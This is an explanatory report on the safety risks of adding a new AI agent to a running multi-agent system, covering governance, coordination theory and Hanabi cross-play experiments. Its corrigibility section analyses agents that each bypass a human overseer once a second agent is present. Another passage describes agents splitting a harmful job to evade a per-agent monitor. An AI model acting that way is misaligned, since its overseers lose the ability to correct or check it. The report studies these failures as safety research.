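# Safety risks of introducing a newly trained AI agent into an existing multi-agent system

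## What it means to add an agent to a running system

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. Most agents that companies now use run on a large language model, which takes instructions in ordinary language. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, even if different organisations run them. Adding a newly trained agent to such a system can cause harm even if the agent passed every test when tested alone, because it now works with agents that had no part in its training.

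A company might handle staff travel with three agents. A request agent turns an employee's message into a trip request, an approval agent checks the request against budget and policy, and a payment agent pays the bill. The company then adds a booking agent, the newcomer, which finds and reserves flights and hotels. The three existing agents are the incumbents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which for all four agents is the company. A handoff is a point at which one agent passes work or information to another.

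Besides its written instructions, the chain depends on conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left or writing the day before the month, and it works only if all parties use the same one. A group may also have norms, which are shared standards of behaviour that it enforces by penalising those who break them. An approval agent that moves careless senders to the back of its queue is enforcing a norm. The group can also show emergent behaviour, which comes from interaction and which no member shows alone. Suppose the booking agent resubmits any request that is still pending, and the approval agent restarts its check whenever a request comes in again. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they can keep a trip pending for ever.

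In mid-2026, companies still rarely built chains of agents on purpose. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. They found that most had several agents but rarely connected them. The exceptions were coding tools, in which one agent starts others to work on parts of a task, and some customer-facing systems, in which a router agent passes a query to a specialist agent and often only one agent is active at a time. The consultations covered only a selection of firms, so they illustrate early practice but don't measure how common it is.

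### Three ways in

The operator can add an extra agent, as the travel company did. It chooses which agent to add and when, and can postpone the addition. But a person does not always make the choice, since some agents can start sub-agents to handle part of a job.

A new agent can also enter the system while the number of agents stays the same. Suppose the company keeps its approval agent but replaces the model inside it with a newer one. A diagram of the system would look the same, but a different model now reads the request agent's messages and writes the replies. If a vendor runs the model, the vendor may decide when to replace it. If several agents run on the same model, one update can replace the model in all of them. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification can recur identically in every running copy, which has no real counterpart in a human workforce.

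The last way an agent can join a system requires no decision by the operator. Suppose a hotel replaces the clerk who answered the booking agent's emails with an agent. The travel company's system now has a fifth agent, which the company has never tested and may not know about. Reid and colleagues warn that operators can easily misjudge such systems, because a service built for human customers or suppliers looks like a system under one organisation's control, but stops being one when a customer uses an AI browser or a personal agent. Consumers can adopt these agents without asking any compliance department.

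The operator also can't count on being told that an agent has joined the system. It could set up separate entrances for people and agents, but an undeclared agent can use the one for people, and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Some agents do identify themselves. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the purchase.

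Computer scientists distinguished fixed from changing populations of agents well before language models. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) defines a closed system as one in which the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together. In an open system, agents may enter and leave at any time, possibly without notifying the others. Nearly all the research in the survey assumed closed systems. This definition does not account for replacing one model with another, because the number of agents stays the same.

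*Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) proposes measuring a system's openness by the complexity of the smallest change its model needs to add or remove one agent. In one of its examples, trains share a tunnel under a controller that has a separate state for each train. Adding a train means adding entries to the controller, while the other trains can stay as they are. By this measure, a system of language-model agents can look very open, since a newcomer that reads and writes plain text can often start work without any edit to the existing agents. This openness is convenient but a little misleading, because the measure counts changes to the design, and an existing agent whose design is unchanged may still behave differently once it receives input from the newcomer.

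### What the newcomer changes

The most visible change is which agents communicate with each other. If the booking agent sits between approval and payment, two new handoffs replace one old one. Reid and colleagues define a link more broadly, as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. If all the travel agents share a calendar, every pair of them has a link. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so adding a fourth agent increases the number of pairs from three to six.

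Adding an agent may also break assumptions that the existing agents rely on, which is harder to notice. The payment agent could safely pay every request it received, because only the approval agent could send it requests. Now its requests come from the booking agent, which may have changed the hotel after approval. The payment agent still follows the same rule, so it may pay for a hotel that was never approved.

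The new agent also brings its own assumptions. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request on in plain text without a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent has obviously malfunctioned, but a form with visibly empty fields would have prompted a question.

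Adding an agent also changes permissions, both its own and those of other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. Over time, other agents start relying on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access and can approve payments under an identity that the rest of the system trusts.

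Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a party that lacks the authority to do something gets a party with that authority to do it. The pattern does not require an attacker. Once the booking agent can spend money, any incumbent agent that can send it a request also has some power to spend money, even though nobody has changed that incumbent's permissions.

Earlier test results also become less informative. The company's tests of the approval agent still describe how it handles the requests it used to receive, but they do not cover what the booking agent will send it. Good results for the booking agent alone cannot show that the two agents are safe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can form an unsafe system even if each is safe on every input in isolation.

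### Who controls entry

How much control an operator has over a new agent depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. This describes the travel company as long as it deals only with its own four agents. The company can refuse a new agent, test it alongside the existing ones, limit its permissions and remove it. It trusts each agent because it knows where the agent came from.

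Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Say the booking agent starts to buy rooms on a marketplace where hotel chains' agents sell them. The marketplace's terms now govern admission. The travel company can press for identity checks or joint tests, but it cannot impose them alone, and it cannot look inside a hotel's agent. A chain could change its agent's model overnight, and unless the rules require disclosure, the other participants could learn of the change only from the agent's behaviour. This tier can apply within a single firm, because Reid and colleagues define an "organisation" as any unit with its own governing authority, down to a team.

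In *open environments*, no common authority exists to make agents identify themselves, and an agent that has cheated can return under a new name. The company may not know whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. It can still limit what its own agent can do so that a hostile counterpart gains little, though this makes the agent less useful. Alternatively, it can deal with agents whose operators have voluntarily adopted the same standards for identity and reputation, an arrangement known as polycentric governance. Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for this as largely immature.

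To keep an agent out, someone must be able to recognise it, examine it and cut it off. In the first tier, the operator can do all three. In the second, the operator shares these powers with the other participants or the mediator. In the third, the operator can do little more than end its own dealings with the agent. Responsibility for the outcome becomes harder to assign with each tier.

Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation moves into a wider tier by its own decisions about where to deploy, but also warn that a customer's agent can enlarge the system without the operator noticing. These claims can be reconciled if what counts is the organisation's earlier decision to accept messages from outside. A company that opens a booking desk to the public has made that decision, perhaps years before any customer owned an agent.

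### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether they should be cooperating.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same clear objective fail to act in ways that achieve it. Agents have the same objective only if they rank all outcomes identically, so two agents competing for one prize do not. Miscoordination would occur, for example, if the request agent wrote 03/04 for 3 April and the booking agent reserved a room for 4 March.

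*Conflict* covers agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility. For example, if personal assistants each reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later, soon nobody can find a table.

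*Collusion* is cooperation that should not happen, and it typically harms someone outside the group. For example, the pricing agents of rival hotels might stop undercutting one another, so guests pay more. Agents can collude without exchanging messages, and agents on the same side can collude too. If the approval agent approves whatever the booking agent submits, the company is relying on a check that no longer works.

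These categories do not correspond exactly to the tiers. Conflict can arise even among agents that all belong to one company. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) includes among the failures of a single organisation's systems the case where each agent pursues a reasonable objective but the combined result is poor. This could happen, for example, if two departments' booking agents drew on the same travel budget.

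Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they note that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes in cases of conflict and collusion, because there the agents' objectives themselves differ from what people want. An operator who replaces an old model with a stronger one could therefore reduce one kind of failure and increase another.

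The division also leaves out failures that have little to do with objectives. If the booking agent invents a confirmation number and the payment agent pays against it, the cause is incompetence. Hammond and colleagues treat incompetence and vulnerability separately, among what they call risk factors, with the spread of errors under network effects and the spread of attacks under security. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues give this kind of failure its own category, propagation and contagion, and place it in the first tier. It requires only a link between two agents and a receiver that accepts what it is sent.

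## Theory: why agents that work well apart can fail together

Miscoordination is the easiest of these failures to study mathematically because the agents all share a goal. Researchers model it as a *fully cooperative game*, in which all players receive the same reward, though each may see only part of the situation. No player can gain at another's expense, so when competent players do badly, the cause is how their choices combine.

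A *policy* is a rule that picks a player's next action from everything that player has seen and done so far. If the game has two roles, such as sender and receiver, a *joint policy* π = (π¹, π²) contains one policy for each. Its *expected return* is the total reward it earns on average:

*J*(π) = E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …]

Here *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the shared rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

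In self-play, a developer trains one agent in both roles and looks for the joint policy with the highest return. That return is the agent's self-play score. To measure how an agent does with a stranger, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a cross-play score. They pair two independently developed agents, *a* and *b*, in both possible ways and take the mean:

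XP(*a*, *b*) = ½ [*J*(*a*¹, *b*²) + *J*(*b*¹, *a*²)]

In this formula, *a*¹ is the policy that agent *a* follows in role 1. If training can produce different policies on different runs, the score also averages over the runs. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of scoring well here without joint training or prior agreement on how to play.

### The price of a misread signal

A game called Cat and Dog shows how far the two scores can diverge. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob stands behind a wall and can guess which it is or decline to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains 0.5 if Bob declines. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, or she can signal to him at no penalty by switching a lamp on or leaving it off. She can also end the game for 1 point.

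The lamp works perfectly if both players read it the same way, but "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions. The pair's average reward depends on who meets whom:

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob guesses only if he sees the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lights the lamp for a cat | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Alice lights the lamp for a dog | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
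| Alice removes the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Let *p* be the chance that Bob shares Alice's convention, and suppose that he always guesses. Signalling then earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, while removing the wall earns a certain 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if *p* > 0.75. With two conventions and no reason to expect one over the other, *p* is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average. Alice would never end the game, since that earns only 1, less than the 5 from removing the wall. Bob's option to decline raises the threshold slightly, to 0.775 if he declines after one signal in ten.

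Training with copies hides this risk because a copy always shares the agent's convention. In self-play *p* is 1, so signalling earns 10 and training steers the agent away from the wall. Longer training only makes the agent more reliable at using a convention that unfamiliar agents may not share. A developer who then tests the agent with another copy sees a score of 10, twice what a cautious agent would get. But two agents that settled on opposite conventions have a cross-play score of −10, while two cautious agents still score 5. Language models can make the same mistake without any training on the game, as Hayler and colleagues found when they had models from different companies play it.

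The cross-play score can also mislead an operator who is adding an agent to a running system, because it averages over roles and a newcomer usually takes only one. A cautious agent paired with a signalling one earns 5 as Alice and 0.5 as Bob, which averages to 2.75. If the booking agent in the travel company only ever sends requests to the payment agent, the operator needs the result for that role alone.

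The threshold also depends on the penalty for being explicit. If removing the wall reduces the payoff by *c*, signalling is better only when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/20, which is 0.995 when *c* is 0.1. Writing "3 April" instead of "03/04" takes the booking agent almost no extra effort, so it should nearly always do so. This is hard in practice because the agent has to notice that its message could be read in two ways, and self-play gives it no reason to.

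### Other-play: training against scrambled copies

One remedy is to change the training so that an agent cannot rely on conventions known only to its training partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward of 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Without a prior agreement, they can only choose at random, so they match one time in ten and their expected reward is 0.1. If a match on one of the levers is worth 0.9 instead of 1, the other nine still look alike, and choosing among them at random gives an expected reward of 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one both players can single out, so choosing it gives them 0.9 every time. Agents trained through self-play would never choose it, because a pair that trains together can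 settle on one of the other levers and get 1.

The nine levers are interchangeable, and *symmetry* is the formal name for this. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play looks for the joint policy that maximises *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

E_φ[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its labels exchanged, and the average gives every symmetry equal weight. In Cat and Dog, one symmetry swaps "on" and "off". If Alice signals, the unswapped Bob understands her and earns the pair 10, while the swapped Bob misreads her and costs them 10. The average is 0. Swapping cats with dogs gives the same result. Removing the wall earns 5 under every relabelling, so other-play selects it.

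Each agent receives its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode. The lamp's positions may then be reversed for one of two copies playing together, so a code that depends on position fails half the time. The agents keep only the habits that work despite the relabelling. When Hu and colleagues trained agents on the lever game, the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but completely failed to coordinate with agents from separate runs. The other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings.

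Hu and colleagues also prove that other-play is the best learning rule that independent designers could agree on. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so other-play's objective equals the return of two players who each scramble their labels independently. Two strangers are in this situation if labels have no meaning, because there is no basis for favouring one relabelled version of a policy over another, and any learning rule must treat them all as equally likely. Other-play picks the policy that does best under that restriction. If one designer uses it, the other can't do better with a different rule.

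The proof assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries, and the method protects only against conflicts between conventions that an exact symmetry connects. If Cat and Dog instead gave a reward of 11 for correctly guessing dog and subtracted 0.01 for lighting the lamp, no relabelling would preserve the rewards, and other-play would become ordinary self-play. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would still earn exactly the same on average, so two independently trained agents could still settle on opposite codes. Real workflows rarely have exact symmetries, and developers aren't given a list of those that exist.

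Labels have meaning to a language model, and this can help agents coordinate. In the same way, two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station because they share an idea of where people meet. But labels can also make an arbitrary choice look like the natural one.

The assumption of a shared learning rule is the more serious obstacle for an operator. Hu and colleagues require their agents to coordinate only with others that were also trained to work with strangers, but incumbents may have been trained to work with one another. Suppose an other-play newcomer plays the lever game with an incumbent that has learned to pull the fourth lever. The newcomer pulls the 0.9 lever and they earn nothing every round, although anyone who watched the incumbent for a minute would know to pull the fourth.

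### Ad hoc teamwork: learning who the partner is

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with teammates it has never met. It allows the newcomer to watch and adapt, and it comes closer to a running system because the existing agents need not have agreed to anything. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) studied a single agent that joins an unknown team in simulated robot soccer with a different playbook from its teammates. They proposed two techniques, one that adapts the newcomer's choice of plays to experience and one that predicts the roles its teammates will take.

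*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) framed the problem as a general research challenge and proposed a test. The tester samples a task and a team that can do it to a minimum standard, then replaces a random member with the candidate agent. The tester does the same with a rival candidate, repeats the comparison over many tasks and teams, and ranks the two candidates by their teams' total scores. This ranking doesn't show whether either candidate improved the team. An operator would also want the original team's score on the same task and a separate count of harmful actions, since a team can finish faster while doing more damage.

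Stone and colleagues considered what they call legacy agents, which nobody can easily alter any more, so the newcomer has to do all the adjusting. Sometimes its best move is to teach the incumbent. In a model they describe, two agents take turns choosing among three options with uncertain payoffs. The newcomer knows the average payoffs. The incumbent doesn't know them, can't choose the best option, and always picks whichever of the other two has given the best results so far. Suppose the averages are 10, 8 and 5, and a run of bad luck has led the incumbent to choose the 5. By choosing the 8 once, the newcomer gives up 2, but if the incumbent sees a good result and switches, the pair gains 3 in every later round. The same mechanism could do harm, because an incumbent that learns from what it sees will also learn from a newcomer's mistakes.

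The standard way to build such an agent starts from a list of partner *types*. For each type the developer prepares a best response, meaning a policy that does as well as possible with a partner of that type. The newcomer begins with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches:

P(type | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | type) × P(type)

The newcomer raises its estimate of a type's probability if that type was more likely than the others to produce the observed behaviour. It then plays the best response to the most likely type, or to the mixture of types weighted by probability.

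Even with a complete list of partner types, an agent needs time to identify its partner. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) used five types of partner in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In the most cramped kitchen, a simple statistical classifier identified the partner correctly 96% of the time after a probing period, but the team using it earned about 130 points, against 188 for a benchmark that was given the partner's type. The probing period probably explains part of the gap, since a longer one makes the identification more reliable but leaves less time to use it.

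#### A partner who is not on the list

The method can fail badly if no type on the list fits. Suppose a newcomer plays repeated rounds of Cat and Dog as Alice. Its list has two types of partner, one that reads "on" as cat and one that reads "on" as dog. The newcomer considers them equally likely at first and assumes that each type follows its convention 90% of the time. The real Bob ignores the lamp and always guesses cat.

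The newcomer probes for three rounds, lighting the lamp only for cats. Bob guesses cat every time, so each round with a cat multiplies the newcomer's odds of "on means cat" by nine, and each round with a dog, when the lamp is off, multiplies its odds of "on means dog" by nine. Because three is an odd number, these updates can't cancel out, and the newcomer finishes at least 90% sure of one type whichever animals it sees. At 90%, it expects Bob to read its signals correctly 82% of the time and the pair to earn 6.4 a round, which is better than the 5 from removing the wall. It therefore chooses to signal, but Bob is right only half the time and the pair earns 0 on average.

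The probabilities on the list always add up to 1, so some type looks best even if all of them are wrong. A designer can guard against this by checking how often the leading type predicts the partner correctly. Here it should be right in nine rounds out of ten but is right in about five. The designer could also add a "none of these" entry that triggers a cautious response, such as removing the wall.

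The example assumes that the newcomer decides only once, as the agents of Wallace and colleagues do to avoid unstable switching between policies. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that keeps revising its estimate during play. In Cat and Dog, such an agent would eventually lose confidence in both conventions and go back to the wall. It would still make mistakes first, and in a live system those might lead to a real hotel bill. Wallace and colleagues drew every partner from the five known types, so their results can't show how an agent copes with an unfamiliar type.

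Whether an operator can write a complete list depends on who controls the incumbents. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) consider a manager agent that assigns office tasks to people and other agents. They find it suitable to assume a fixed set of worker policies when the possible behaviours are well understood, which they think is often true of defined AI workers. The assumption may hold for four agents that one company built and has logged for a year. It is much harder to defend if a vendor can replace the model inside one of those agents overnight. Masters and colleagues also treat coordination with changing teams as an open problem.

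### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Besides failing at its task, a group of agents can lack a safety property that each of its members has. The most detailed theoretical work is on *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or switch it off.

In the usual model, the *off-switch game*, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Only the human knows how much they would value the action. Waiting lets the agent benefit from that knowledge, because the human will tend to approve a good action and stop a bad one. An agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

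The human may make mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, follow earlier work in letting a number β stand for how erratic the human is. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the agent is corrigible exactly when

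|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent defers to a human as long as its uncertainty is large compared with its confidence. It has less reason to defer when the human is more erratic.

The paper then adds another agent. In its example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign directly, wait for the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1. With β = 1, the limit for deferring is 0.5, so each agent on its own would narrowly prefer to wait.

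The table lists the payoff each agent expects from every combination, with agent 1's estimate first. Both agents receive the same real payoff, and their estimates differ only because their beliefs differ.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
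| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). But if both wait, agent 1 can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Once both have launched, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. No other combination of definite choices has this property, so this is the game's only pure *Nash equilibrium*. Both agents have bypassed the manager, and by their own estimates both are worse off than if they had both waited.

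Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent believes is harmful. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the other agent launches, the test for corrigibility applies to the difference an agent's own action makes. For agent 1, that difference is 0.4 times its own campaign's value minus 0.4 times the other's. The difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit falls to 0.16, and agent 1 is well past it.

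If the joint value were the sum of the two separate values, agent 1 would add the value of its own campaign, whatever agent 2 did. The test would be the same as before, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then carries over from the members to the group, for any number of agents. Separate advertising budgets might achieve this. But a small interaction between the campaigns can break the result, even when the agents don't disagree. If launching both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its own at 0.4 will wait when alone and launch when the other does, because 0.55 is over the limit. Agrawal and colleagues report similar breakdowns for several other ways of combining the values, although their theorem proves only that such cases exist.

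Their model assumes a single human overseer who knows the true values but chooses imperfectly. Their failure results concern two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and do not revise their own. The value of a joint action depends only on the values of the separate actions. If the agents were certain of the values and the human never erred, waiting would always be at least as good as any other choice. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), covers more specialised cases, including one where a defending agent faces an adversary, and derives what the defender must believe to keep asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a LessWrong forum post, shows that even with one agent, this kind of corrigibility can disappear if the game repeats, the human is irrational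 or feedback has a cost.

A deployed language-model agent doesn't calculate expected values in this way. Its willingness to wait comes from training, instructions and permissions. If the payment system rejects every transaction without a manager's approval, an agent has no "launch" option to choose. Operators therefore can't use the theoretical model to estimate how likely a group is to bypass its overseer. The model does show that testing agents separately can miss changes in how they behave together. Agrawal and colleagues define individual corrigibility as an agent's behaviour when all the others are off, which is how a developer tests an agent in isolation. The advertising firm's incumbent and the newcomer would both pass that test, but the incumbent's behaviour would still change as soon as the newcomer arrived.

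Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a monitor examining each agent separately may find nothing wrong if several agents divide a harmful job into harmless-looking parts.

### When self-play does prepare an agent for strangers

Self-play has nevertheless produced agents that beat unfamiliar opponents at chess, Go and poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, however unexpectedly it plays. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, a partner that behaves unexpectedly leaves both players worse off.

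In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) ask how far this guarantee extends to games with more players. They measure an agent's *vulnerability*, the payoff it gets with its training partners minus the worst payoff it could get with a specified set of new partners. If Alice signals and the new partners include Bobs of both conventions, her vulnerability is 10 − (−10) = 20.

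Self-play among more than two players creates a problem that two-player contests don't have. The agents learn from a shared history, so their choices can become correlated, much as drivers at a junction coordinate by a traffic light. New agents don't share that history, so they can't use it to coordinate with the others. MacQueen and Wright show that this problem disappears in *constant-sum polymatrix games*, where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player contests, and all players' payoffs add up to a fixed total.

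That structure alone doesn't protect an agent. In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. The situation is stable because an attacker that switched to player 0 on its own would gain nothing and leave itself open to the other. But if new agents replace both attackers and attack player 0 together, player 0 loses the full stake twice. It had never learned to defend itself because its training partners attacked each other instead.

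The missing condition is *subgame stability*: an equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in every two-player contest. Let *g* be the most that a player could gain by changing its strategy in any one contest, and let *d* be the largest difference between the real game's payoffs and those of the nearest suitable polymatrix game. For *n* players, the vulnerability of a strategy learned by self-play is then at most

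(*n* − 1)*g* + 2*d*

The first part adds up because opponents in a polymatrix game can each do as much harm as possible without coordinating. The bound also requires self-play to use a *no-regret* algorithm, under which an agent's average gain from switching to any one fixed strategy shrinks to zero over time.

MacQueen and Wright checked the conditions on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a game with only eight cards. When they considered only strategies produced by self-play, *g* averaged 0.004 and *d* averaged 0.009, which puts the bound at roughly 0.026. The bounds they calculated were on average 2.5 times the largest loss they observed when mixing strategies from separate training runs. Both *g* and *d* were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on conventions to give each other hints. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players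 of multiplayer Texas hold 'em also stay within a part of the game where the conditions hold, but the game is too large to check directly.

The guarantee applies to competitive games, but a chain of agents that hand work to one another is closer to a cooperative game like Hanabi than to poker. The guarantee could be useful where a company's agent haggles with a hotel's agent over the price of a room, because whatever one side saves, the other loses. Even then, it protects only the agent's own payoff and doesn't prevent the agent from harming a guest or a rival hotel. Each additional player also adds another *g* to the bound, and because a newcomer changes the game, the operator would have to estimate *g* and *d* again after it joined.

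## Experiments with pairs of agents that never trained together

Researchers test game theory's predictions by building agents separately, pairing them for the first time and comparing their cross-play and self-play scores. Nearly all these experiments use games with a shared score, so a bad result points to miscoordination.

### Hanabi

For years the standard test was Hanabi, a card game in which a team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and regains one with each discard. Each card that fits earns a point, up to 25, and the third card that doesn't fit ends the game.

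Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, two partners might agree that a hint about blue also means "play your newest card". Agents that train together develop such codes without anyone designing them.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, where it meant shuffling the card colours during training. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method, and also tried adding a training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard. For each combination they trained twelve agents, which differed in network design and random starting point, and paired them with one another.

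| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods' self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those scores could not have told the worst method from the best. In one failed SAD pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but not codes that treat all colours alike. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group.

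Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Its success with similarly trained agents therefore did not carry over to people, who had learned the game in another way.

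In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate runs of one program can stand in for programs written by different teams. They made 22 versions of the training method other-play by varying details such as the network type and learning schedule. They trained each version eight times on a cooperative game called Yokai and dropped the 11 versions that played badly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version scored an average of 4.89 together and agents from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Coding details therefore mattered little when the method was the same. The experiment covers only one game and one method, and an operator can't assume that its existing agents share a method.

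A drop in score when partners change shows that the old partners shared a convention, but not which one. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure the effect of conventions more directly. For every card played, they calculate the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compare it with how often such plays fail. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. For people with AI partners the difference was 16.4 points, while pairs of simple rule-based agents failed 0.6 points more often than predicted.

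How often people's plays failed depended heavily on their partner, even when the literal risk was similar. People playing with three different agents chose cards with a 38–41% literal chance of failure. Of those plays, 34.4% failed with an agent that picked hints without regard to what it wanted the person to do, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two, which reasoned about intentions.

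Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, then blocked conventions in trained agents. When one convention was blocked at a time, the agents lost few points because they conveyed some of the same meaning in other ways. When several were blocked together, the agents lost 1.84 points, although the separate losses added up to only 0.77. If conventions in working systems behave similarly, a new agent could break one without much visible effect and do real damage only when it breaks several.

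*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. When different models played together, they scored between what the weaker and the stronger model achieved with their own copies. Their scores did not collapse like those of the agents Hu and colleagues studied, which had learned Hanabi by playing it. One likely reason is that a hint also has a literal meaning. A language model that doesn't know its partner's codes can still use the fact that a card is blue, whereas a SAD agent has learned to read the hint as something else.

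The comparison is limited because these models also had fewer points to lose. Hayler and colleagues point out that the best scores relied on software that worked out which cards each player could be holding. They also note that teams that lost all their lives kept their points, whereas earlier work usually gave them zero. Specialised agents trained to play with unfamiliar partners now score above 24.

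### Nine small games

Hanabi requires memory, planning and arithmetic as well as coordination, so it is hard to tell why a pair failed. Hayler and colleagues therefore gave language models nine much smaller games, each built around a single difficulty. One was Cat and Dog, the game with the lamp and the wall. Another, based on a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that each kept yielding to the other, had two agents swap ends of a tunnel with a stretch too narrow for both. A third had a bridge that collapsed if both agents stayed on it for more than one turn. The researchers told each agent that its partner would be independent and that it should aim for the best result with such a partner.

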